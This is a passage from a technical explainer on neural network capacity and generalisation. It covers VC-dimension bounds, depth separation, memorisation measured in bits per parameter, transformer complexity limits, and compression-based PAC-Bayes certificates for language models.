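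The class does not shatter every set. For example, no value of $a$ gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels 1, 1, 0 and 1. Up to full turns, the first two labels put $a$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, and the third narrows this to between $\pi/3$ and $\pi/2$. Then $4a$ lies between $4\pi/3$ and $2\pi$, where the sine is negative, so the fourth label cannot be 1. According to *Structure of universal formulas* (2023), functions of the form $c\sin(\omega x)$ can come arbitrarily close to any real values on a set of points if no combination of the points with integer coefficients (not all zero) adds up to zero.

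Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, used the same shifting of digits to store pictures of animals, small colour images and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", each in one real number. The decoding formula is smooth and short:

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\big(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\big).$$

The formula returns the stored values in order at $x = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, each to about $\tau$ bits. Nothing is learned, and the formula has no predictive value beyond the stored data.

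The trick depends on unlimited precision. By Boué's calculation, 1,000 values at 8 bits each require a parameter with about 2,400 decimal digits, far more than any standard number format provides. If $a$ has only $b$ bits, it can take at most $2^b$ values, so the class has at most $2^b$ functions and a VC dimension of at most $b$. *Coresets for Data Discretization and Sine Wave Fitting* (2022) gives a similar bound for fitting a sine to $n$ data points. If the frequency must be a whole number from 1 to $N$, the VC dimension is at most of order $\log(nN)$. In the other direction, *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) constructs graph neural networks with a modified sine activation function that can shatter $b$ graphs using a single parameter of about $b$ bits.

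The same counting argument shows that any model with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each has VC dimension at most $bW$. How close a model gets to this limit depends on how easily it can extract the digits of its parameters.

### Networks whose capacity follows the parameter count

Extracting digits is much harder with the units in ordinary networks than with a sine. A *sign unit*, like the three-input unit, outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A *rectified linear unit* (ReLU) outputs the sum itself if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Networks of either kind have a finite VC dimension even when their weights are real numbers of unlimited precision.

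Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, give the best known limits for networks with $W$ parameters in $L$ layers. For sign units, the largest possible VC dimension is of order $W\log W$, a result from earlier work by several researchers. For ReLU units it lies between

$$c\,WL\log(W/L) \quad\text{and}\quad C\,WL\log W$$

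for some constants $c$ and $C$. Depth therefore has no effect on the order of the limit for sign units, but it multiplies the limit for ReLU units.

The upper bounds come from counting the possible labellings of $m$ fixed inputs as the parameters vary. On each input, a first-layer unit's weighted sum is linear in that unit's parameters, so it is zero along a flat surface in parameter space. These surfaces divide the space into regions, and changing the parameters within a region does not switch any first-layer unit on or off for any of the $m$ inputs.

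With sign units, the first layer's outputs are constant within each region, so the second layer presents the same counting problem with its own parameters. Multiplying the counts for all layers gives at most $(4em)^W$ labellings. To shatter the $m$ inputs, the network must produce all $2^m$ labellings, which requires

$$m \le W\log_2(4em).$$

The right-hand side grows only logarithmically with $m$, so $m$ cannot exceed order $W\log W$.

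With ReLU units, the first layer's outputs still vary within a region, so the second layer's sums depend on the parameters of both layers, the third layer's sums on those of the first three, and so on. Each layer's count has an exponent that includes all the earlier parameters, and the exponents can add up to $LW$ instead of $W$. Parameters near the input are included in more of these exponents, so they can contribute more to the bound.

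A network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and one output unit has $100 \times 101 + 101 = 10{,}201$ parameters. The full formulas of Bartlett and colleagues give upper bounds on its VC dimension of about 135,500 with sign units and 270,000 with ReLU units, or about 13 and 26 per parameter.

The proof of the lower bound uses a ReLU network that extracts binary digits from its weights. The network reproduces a table of arbitrary 0s and 1s with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where each input specifies one row and one column. It stores each row as a single weight with $m$ binary digits. The first layer selects the weight for the row, and later layers strip off its digits until they reach the right column. For 1,000 rows and 10 columns, the construction needs 1,322 parameters in 53 layers. It can reproduce any such table, so its VC dimension is at least 10,000, the total number of binary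 digits in the row weights.

A sine can extract any digit in one step, whereas this network needs more layers to extract later digits. Bartlett and colleagues prove that no ReLU network can avoid this, since it can compute whether an $m$-bit number is odd or even only if $m$ is at most of order $L\log(W/L)$. The parameter count is therefore a fair guide to maximum capacity among networks of the same type and similar depth.

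### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired, provided the hidden layer can have as many units as necessary. This is the best-known theorem about what networks can represent, and it includes no parameter count.

A network of sign units can approximate a function of one input $x$ between 0 and 1 with a staircase. Each unit switches on at a certain value of $x$ and adds one step to the output. If the slope of the target function never exceeds 1 in magnitude, 50 equal intervals keep the error at or below 0.01. With ten inputs, a grid this fine has $50^{10}$ cells, or about $10^{17}$, and the staircase method needs a value for each of them, plus another hidden layer to pick out the right cell.

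Smoother functions need fewer parameters to approximate. Bartlett and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Dmitry Yarotsky that covers functions of $d$ inputs with $n$ continuous derivatives. A ReLU network can approximate any such function to within an error of $\varepsilon$ using at most on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/n}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ weights. If $d = 10$, the exponent $d/n$ is 10 for functions with one derivative but only 1 for functions with ten.

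A network with $W$ 16-bit parameters can compute at most $2^{16W}$ functions, but there are $2^{2^{100}}$ Boolean functions of 100 variables. To be able to represent all of them, a network of any design would need almost $10^{29}$ parameters.

The theorem is therefore about the union of the classes over all widths, which has infinite VC dimension. An actual network has a fixed width, and its class is much smaller. Gradient descent may also fail to find the approximating weights, as it does for parity.

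### What depth adds

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in what they represent. The standard example is the *tent map*, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

$$T(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } 0 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2 - 2x & \text{if } \tfrac12 < x \le 1. \end{cases}$$

Two ReLU units compute it, since $T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12)$ on this interval. Applying the map to its own output gives two tents. As $x$ moves from 0 to 1/2, $T(x)$ covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so $T(T(x))$ goes through one complete tent, and it goes through another as $x$ moves from 1/2 to 1. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so after $k$ applications the graph is a sawtooth with $2^k$ straight pieces.

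A deep network can do this with two units per layer. For $k = 10$ it has 20 hidden units and 61 parameters, and its graph has 1,024 pieces. In a network with one hidden layer and one input, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so matching the sawtooth takes 1,023 hidden units and about 3,070 parameters. For $k = 20$ the deep network needs 40 hidden units and the shallow one more than a million.

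A small shallow network cannot even approximate the sawtooth closely. The sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1 at the points $0, 1/1024, 2/1024, \ldots, 1$. A shallow network with 100 hidden units has at most 101 straight pieces, so its output crosses the level 1/2 at most 101 times. If the network predicts 1 when its output is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, its prediction stays the same over long runs of these points and is wrong on at least 462 of the 1,025.

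Matus Telgarsky proved a general version in 2016. A network with about $L^{1/3}$ layers needs on the order of $2^{L^{1/3}}$ units to approximate some ReLU networks that have $L$ layers and on the order of $L$ units.

The result depends on how the input is encoded. The sawtooth's value at $i/1024$ is the last binary digit of $i$, so if the network received $i$ as a string of binary digits, a single unit could copy the last one. Much less is known about depth for binary inputs, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) explains why. A few ReLU units can replace one sign unit, so proving that some function with binary inputs and outputs requires a deep ReLU network would also prove that it requires a deep network of sign units. Theorists have almost no results of that kind.

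### Counting distinct functions

The sawtooth is one function that suits deep networks, so it does not show that deep networks compute more functions overall. Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, compared the total number of functions that deep and shallow networks can compute.

They start from a symmetry. If two units in the same hidden layer trade places and take all their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network computes the same function as before. A layer of $U$ units has $U!$ possible orders. If each of the $W$ parameters can take $V$ values, there are $V^W$ settings, and the number of distinct functions is at most about

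$$\frac{V^W}{U_1!\,U_2!\cdots U_L!},$$

where $U_1, \ldots, U_L$ are the sizes of the hidden layers. For a given number of parameters, a deep network usually has fewer units in each layer, so the product of factorials is smaller.

The approximation can be far off for small networks. Suppose a network has one input and four hidden units, each with an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight. If each of these 12 parameters can take two values, there are $2^3 = 8$ possible units. Since order is irrelevant, there are 330 ways to choose four units, but the formula gives only $4{,}096/24 \approx 171$. The formula undercounts because a setting with identical units has fewer than 24 different rearrangements. The proof handles these settings with Burnside's lemma, a rule for counting arrangements under a symmetry. They make up a smaller share of all settings as $V$ grows.

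Szymanski and colleagues then took two 12-parameter networks and tried every combination of parameter values, with each parameter set to −1, 0 or 1. They compared outputs at 1,001 inputs between −1 and 1 and counted settings with nearly identical outputs as one function. The sigmoid and tanh units in the table have S-shaped curves instead of the ReLU's bend.

| | One hidden layer of 4 units | Two hidden layers of 2 units |
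|---|---|---|
| Parameter settings | 531,441 | 531,441 |
| Distinct formulas, for an unspecified type of unit | 27,405 | 132,921 |
| Distinct functions, sigmoid units | 2,121 | 16,169 |
| Distinct functions, tanh units | 321 | 2,165 |
| Distinct functions, ReLU units | 277 | 689 |

The deeper network computes more functions in every row, but the type of unit matters at least as much as the depth. ReLU networks lose so many functions partly because a ReLU outputs 0 for every negative sum. How unevenly the settings are distributed among the functions is a separate question that matters to the parameter-share view.

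For large networks, the symmetry makes little difference to the capacity bounds. Suppose the million parameters of the earlier 16-bit network are the weights between 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units. The logarithm of the number of settings is 11.1 million, and dividing that number by 1,000! lowers the logarithm by only about 5,900, so the finite-class bound is still vacuous at 50,000 examples. Other settings might also represent the same function, which could reduce the count much further, but a network this large has too many settings to list.

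### How many bits a trained network stores

One can instead measure how much arbitrary information a network can memorize in training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens (units of text), each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. These sequences have no pattern to learn, and each contains exactly $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits of information.

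A model that assigns a sequence the probability $p$ can compress it to $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a trained model compresses a random 704-bit sequence to 100 bits, it must have stored 604 bits about it. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over the whole training set and repeated this with larger and larger sets. The total rose to a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity.

Their models had between 1 and 8 layers, and the largest in their table of results had 6.86 million parameters. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when the models used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 bits with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%. Gradient descent evidently makes little use of the extra digits that the sine trick depends on. These figures are lower limits on what the networks could store, since a better training method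 might find better settings. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the related point that a training algorithm may reach only part of the class, so the effective capacity can be smaller than the nominal one.

Other experiments confirm that storage is roughly proportional to parameter count, but they find different numbers of bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on made-up biographies for *Physics of Language Models* (2024) and found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, provided the model saw each fact 1,000 times. Reducing the trained weights to 8 bits did not lower this figure, but reducing them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on another family of transformers and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter, though storage still grew linearly with model size.

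Where the parameters are also matters. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, froze a small language model and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters. Most of their adapters used LoRA, a method that adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. They placed adapters of nearly equal size in different parts of the model and trained them on random sequences:

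| Trained parameters | Number | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on the feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on the attention layers | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Extra input vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

When Tan and colleagues trained all 2.2 million parameters of a transformer, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier figure for 32-bit precision. They also attached a larger adapter to a frozen model with random weights, where it stored 0.71 bits per parameter. Adding one trainable number that scaled the model's output raised this to 3.23. Without it, the frozen model could not give any token a probability above about 2%.

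In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise $N$ random facts of the form "subject, relation, object". The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of $N$, which seems at first to contradict the proportionality. For 49,920 facts, a width of about 19 was enough, with 4,617 parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers.

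That count leaves out the embedding table, which has one vector for each subject, object and relation. With 16,643 vectors of 19 numbers, the table has about 316,000 parameters, 99% of the total. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so the model stores about 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report between 2.04 and 2.19 for their six largest datasets. Their experiment shows that most of the storage capacity can be in the embedding table, but it does not show that the number of bits per parameter can keep growing.

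Training also affected the result. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the embedding table had to grow faster than the number of facts. With width fixed at 8, adding layers increased capacity less than proportionally, although the VC bounds allow depth to multiply capacity. The deeper models were still improving late in training, so a longer run might narrow this gap.

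In theory a transformer can do much better. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that, up to logarithmic factors, $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to memorise $N$ labels. But $N$ arbitrary binary labels contain $N$ bits, so each parameter would have to hold about $\sqrt{N}$ bits. A million labels would need roughly 1,000 parameters with 1,000 bits each, a precision nobody uses in training.

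### What a transformer can compute in a fixed number of layers

Transformers have a further limit that extra parameters do not remove. Theorists describe it with *threshold circuits*, which are networks of sign units with binary inputs. The class $TC^0$ consists of the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers for all input lengths and a number of units that grows at most polynomially with input length. *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) lists majority, integer division, and the sum and product of any number of integers among the problems in $TC^0$.

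A transformer layer consists of such operations, since it multiplies, adds and divides numbers. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that threshold circuits of fixed depth can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. Such a transformer can therefore compute only functions in $TC^0$ in one pass. Widening its layers adds parameters without adding sequential steps.

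Suppose someone repeatedly swaps two of five cups, and the task is to give the final order after $n$ swaps. This problem is among the hardest in $NC^1$, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits of two-input logic gates whose depth is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Logarithmic depth is enough because a circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps. If $TC^0$ is smaller than $NC^1$, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem in one pass for every $n$. A large enough transformer could still solve it for all sequences of up to, say, 50 swaps, because the limit applies only to unbounded lengths.

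Intermediate reasoning steps remove this obstacle. If the transformer writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it can work out each new order from just the previous one and the next swap. The parameters stay the same, but the number of sequential operations grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that, under some technical conditions, a transformer that takes a number of steps proportional to the input length can do any task that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do, including this one. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

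The limits on both kinds of transformer still rest on unproved assumptions. For a single pass, the assumption is that $TC^0$ is smaller than $NC^1$. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* described strong lower bounds for $TC^0$ as a central open problem, and the major complexity results of the following autumn do not separate the two classes. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams read OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication and concluded that it also contains a lower bound for general Boolean circuits that grows faster than linearly in the input size. Earlier bounds for comparable problems were linear, and the new one would be only slightly higher. Separating the classes would require showing that some problem in $NC^1$ needs more than polynomially many units at every fixed depth.

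For transformers with polynomially many reasoning steps, the assumption is that P differs from NP. Anthropic has published a computer-checked proof, credited to its model Claude, of Valiant's conjecture, the algebraic counterpart of that statement. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that this does not settle P versus NP. The exponential time hypothesis is a stronger assumption. It implies that certain logic puzzles need a number of reasoning steps exponential in their number of variables. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in autumn 2026 that one of their models had disproved the hypothesis. If it has been disproved, any limit on transformers that relies on it needs a different proof.

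## The view that code length matters, not class size

The finite-class bound is vacuous for a large network because it treats all the functions the network could compute the same way. Defenders of the code-length view, among them Wilson, Sanae Lotfi and Marc Finzi, rank the functions before seeing the data. A function near the top of the ranking gets a strong guarantee, no matter how many other functions the class contains.

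### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The finite-class bound gives each function the same share, $\delta/|H|$, of the allowed failure probability. The proof only requires the shares to add up to at most $\delta$, so they can be unequal. We can therefore choose a *prior*, a set of weights $P(h)$ that add up to at most 1, and give each function $h$ the share $P(h)\delta$.

Wilson sets out the rest of the proof. For a loss between 0 and 1, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is

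$$P\big(L_D(h) \ge L_S(h) + t\big) \le e^{-2mt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $P(h)\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives each function its own margin. By the union bound, the chance that any function exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

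This is the *countable-hypothesis bound*, and it does not include the size of the class. The class can be infinite, even with infinite VC dimension, as long as its functions can be listed one after another. With a uniform prior, $P(h) = 1/|H|$, the bound reduces to the finite-class bound for imperfect functions, but without the factor of 2 inside the logarithm, because this version limits errors in only one direction.

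Suppose the learner may return any of the 256 Boolean functions of three variables. The prior divides half of its probability equally among the 47 functions of the three-input unit and the other half equally among the remaining 209. Then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $\ln 94 \approx 4.54$ for majority and $\ln 418 \approx 6.04$ for parity. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.068 for majority and 0.073 for parity. Restricting the class to the 47 functions would lower the penalty for majority only to 0.065 and would exclude parity.

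The method is structural risk minimisation with one function in each class. Such classes have VC dimension 0, so the penalty depends only on the weights.

Wilson stresses that the prior does not have to be true. The training method need not use it, and a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false. However, the weights add up to at most 1, so no more than $2^k$ functions can have a weight of $2^{-k}$ or more. This means that only a few functions can have a good guarantee, however large the class is.

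### From weights to file sizes

For a neural network, the usual way to choose the weights is to choose a code. Let each function have its own string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another (a *prefix-free* code). If someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, the chance that the tosses begin with the string for $h$ is $2^{-\ell(h)}$, where $\ell(h)$ is the length of the string. The tosses cannot begin with two different strings from the code, so these chances add up to at most 1 and can serve as a prior. The penalty becomes

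$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

An ordinary file format may not be prefix-free, but Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) show in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that adding $2\log_2 L + 1$ bits to each file of $L$ bits is enough to make the format prefix-free. For a file of 8 million bits, that is 47 extra bits.

Take a billion examples, treated as independent, and $\delta = 0.01$. A model stored in 8 million bits, or one megabyte, has a penalty of

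$$\sqrt{\frac{8{,}000{,}000 \times 0.693 + 4.6}{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.05.$$

If its training error is 10%, its true error is at most about 15%. An uncompressed model with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each takes 1.6 billion bits and has a penalty of about 0.74. Even with zero training error, its error bound would be worse than the 50% error of guessing between two equally common labels. Even if the two models had the same architecture and number of parameters, the penalty would depend only on the length of the file.

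The guarantee holds only if the code, like the class in the capacity bounds, is fixed before anyone sees the data. The architecture, the random starting weights and the decompression program can all be part of the code without adding to its length, provided nobody uses the training data to choose them. The guarantee also covers only the function that the file reproduces. If compression changes the model's outputs, the original model has no guarantee, and the bound must use the compressed model's training error.

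### The shortest program as a measure of simplicity

The most general code of this kind is a programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function, $K(h)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and the corresponding prior, $2^{-K(h)}$, is named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. No algorithm can compute $K(h)$ in general, but an upper limit is enough for a bound, and the length of any program that reproduces the function provides one. A compressed file together with a fixed script for loading it is such a program. One can therefore train a model by any method, measure its training error and the size of its compressed file, and substitute both into the formula.

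Sterkenburg's objection that simplicity depends on the language applies here too. Wilson replies with the invariance theorem. Adding a compiler lets a program written in one language run in another, so $K(h)$ differs between two languages by at most the length of the shortest compiler between them. Wilson estimates this length at kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data.

The reply works for large datasets and ordinary languages. A one-kilobyte compiler adds 8,000 bits, which produces a negligible penalty with a billion examples. With 50,000 examples, those bits alone would produce a penalty of 0.24. A contrived language can need a compiler of any length.

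The bound is useful only if there is a short program with a low training error. Wilson cites experiments by Goldblum and others in which neural networks, especially large transformers, tended towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. Wilson thinks real-world data has the same tendency, which would explain why one kind of model can do well on text, images and tables. The theorem holds whether or not these tendencies exist. On random labels, a network can reach a low training error only by storing the labels, so its file is long and its bound is poor.

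### PAC-Bayes

The *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea from one function to a distribution over functions. After training, the learner has a distribution $Q$ and draws a function from it for each prediction. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, give a typical version:

$$L_D(Q) \le L_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{m}{\delta}}{2m}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

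Here $L_D(Q)$ and $L_S(Q)$ are average errors over functions drawn from $Q$. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL, measures how much $Q$ differs from the prior. If $Q$ puts all its probability on a single function $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, and the result nearly matches the countable-hypothesis bound.

Spreading $Q$ over several functions lowers the penalty. In the earlier example, nine of the three-input unit's 47 functions fit a sample of three examples. Under a uniform prior, the divergence is $\ln 47 \approx 3.85$ if the learner chooses one of the nine, but $\ln(47/9) \approx 1.65$ if it draws at random from all nine, because it no longer has to specify which one. The guarantee then covers their average true error, which is 26% if majority is the right answer. Spreading $Q$ also lowers the penalty in a network when many nearby parameter settings work equally well, since the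 parameters then need fewer digits.

Hypotheses can also be prompts. Madras and colleagues kept a language model fixed and searched for a prompt that made it detect hate speech. The prior for each prompt was the probability that a language model gave to the prompt's text after a short handwritten description of the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a divergence of 17.4 and a training error of 13.1%. A related PAC-Bayes formula bounded its true error at 46.8% with 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%.

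A much longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had a lower training error of 8.7% but a divergence of 83.3. Its error bound was above 100%, and its test error was 14.1%. The bounds are loose, but here the more probable prompt also did better on new data.

### Certificates for whole documents

By 2022 researchers had useful bounds for image classifiers. Wilson cites one that, with at least 95% probability, limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Bounds for language models were harder to obtain, partly because their usual loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

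*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) limits the loss by mixing the model's predictions with random guessing. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the mixed model gives every token a probability of at least $\alpha/V$ for a chosen $\alpha$, so its loss never exceeds $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 18.9 bits. The bound multiplies its penalty by the range of the loss. Random guessing has a loss of $\log_2 V = 15.62$ bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

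Tokens in a text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as a single example and averaged the loss over its tokens. That leaves far fewer examples than tokens, so the model has to fit in a very small compressed file to compensate. They trained GPT-2 models from random starting weights and let the weights change only in ways that a short list of numbers could describe. A fixed random projection expanded the list into low-rank LoRA matrices. The file needed to contain only the list, with each number rounded to one of a few levels, because a random seed reproduces everything else.

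For the version with 124 million parameters, trained on the OpenWebText dataset, the certified loss was 12.12 bits per token. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model. The same architecture trained normally had a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits. However, compression made the model much worse. Its validation loss was 10.53 bits per token, against 4.35 for the normally trained model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

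Lotfi and colleagues also reported that larger models had better bounds. Four models with 354 to 849 million parameters had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. All four bounds were slightly lower than the smallest model's, but they did not fall steadily with size. The comparison may understate the advantage of size, since the team tuned the smallest model most thoroughly.

### Certificates for single tokens

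A dataset has many more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted every token as an example, even though the tokens depend on one another. At each position, they compared the model's actual loss with its expected loss if the next token were redrawn from the same source after the same preceding text. The difference averages zero whatever the preceding text. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to sequences with this property, limits how far the average over all positions can differ from zero.

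The certified quantity is therefore the average loss when the contexts are those in the dataset and only the next token is new, which is narrower than the loss on new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this still requires generalisation, because many tokens could plausibly follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this quantity had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks.

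With billions of examples, the file could be much larger, and rounding the weights of ordinary trained models was enough. Meta's LLaMA 2 models in the table had about 2 bits per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens in the dataset | Certified loss (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 9 billion | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 9 billion | 8.50 | 15.62 |
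| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 9 billion | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These were the first certificates for models that people used, and the rounded GPT-2 small still generated good text. Simple word statistics do not account for its bound. The best certificate for a model that predicts from the previous token alone was 10.5 bits, and using the previous two tokens raised it to 15.3 bits because the table of statistics became much larger.

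Within each family, however, the bound gets worse as the model grows. At 2 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 billion bits to encode. If the loss has a range of 15 bits, the penalty is about 3 bits for this model and about 1 bit for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's better fit does not offset its larger penalty. Larger models predict text better in practice, but a bound based on a code whose length grows in proportion to the parameter count does not reflect this.

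### Models that grow along with their data

Finzi and colleagues asked what happens when the data grow too. They used Pythia, a family of openly released models, at checkpoints where each model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They also proved a sharper inequality. Let $C$ be the length of the code per training token, in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The certified loss, also in nats, is at most

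$$\text{training loss} + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{loss from rounding the weights}.$$

$\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies around its expected value under the model's own predictions, and $\sqrt{2C}$ comes from mixing random guesses into those predictions. The main term is proportional to $C$, whereas Azuma's inequality gives one proportional to $\sqrt{C}$. For a typical case with 3 bits per parameter, the paper's estimates are about 1/9 for $C$ and 11 for $\ln V$. The main term is then 1.2 nats, compared with 2.6 from Azuma's inequality. All the terms together add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of around 2, while random guessing has a loss of 11.

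In the evaluation, they rounded the weights to 4 bits and found that the certified loss fell as the models grew from 70 million parameters into the billions. They left out the largest, 12-billion-parameter model because its weights did not round properly. Rounding increased the loss by a fraction of a nat. The certificate still covers only new tokens in contexts from the training data.

The title's claim needs qualifying. With 4 bits and 20 tokens per parameter, $C$ is the same at every model size, so the two largest terms of the gap don't change. Only $\Sigma$ and the loss from rounding shrink as models grow, and both are small.

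Finzi and colleagues used *prequential coding* to argue that $C$ itself should fall. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text piece by piece, using the current model's predictions to compress each piece, and both train on that piece before the next is sent. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The message length is the sum of the losses during training, and the number of parameters does not enter the calculation.

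Most of this message describes the text rather than the model. Finzi and colleagues therefore subtracted the bits the finished model would need to encode the same text. The remainder grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count. But it is only an estimate, since nobody can rebuild the model from it, and at these sizes it was larger than the 4-bit file.

### A certificate based on internal features

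In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (February 2026), Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tried to avoid compressing the weights. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They kept the language model and the autoencoder fixed and treated each set of features that the autoencoder might be allowed to use as a hypothesis, so the bound counted these sets instead of the weights.

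On 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens, the certified loss was 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. For Google's Gemma-2B, it was 13.60, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. The certificates apply to the original models, so no quality is lost, and they cover whole sequences instead of single tokens in known contexts.

They are nonetheless weak evidence for the code-length view. The models were fixed before anyone drew the test sequences, so the bounds needed no penalty for choosing among functions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the measured loss gives a tighter bound. For GPT-2 small, it would add less than 0.1 bits to a measured loss of about 7.4 bits. Their penalty for the choice of features added about 7 bits, so nearly half of the certified loss comes from this penalty.

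Much of that penalty comes from a crude count. Keeping 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features is the same as dropping 177, so basing the estimate on the dropped features would reduce the penalty to about 1.4 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal defend the method as a way to relate generalisation to a model's internal structure. But a test on held-out data certifies any fixed model, whether or not its features are sparse.

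### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) returns to the training process and presents a much shorter code that does allow the model to be rebuilt. A prequential message specifies the exact training text, including all its unpredictable details. A model trained on different text from the same source would be about as good, so most of those details are unnecessary.

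Their code describes a *student* model, with the help of a *teacher* that trains on real data. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on the student's starting weights, its training rule and a random seed. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text from its own predictions.
2. The teacher accepts one of them, under a random rule that makes the accepted batch distributed as if the teacher had written it.
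3. The sender records the number of the accepted batch, and the student trains on that batch.

The receiver uses the same seed to regenerate the accepted batch and trains an identical student on it, without needing the teacher. The message for each step takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ bits, plus a small overhead that is negligible for large batches. Here $Q$ is now the teacher's distribution over batches, $P$ is the student's, and the logarithm is in base 2.

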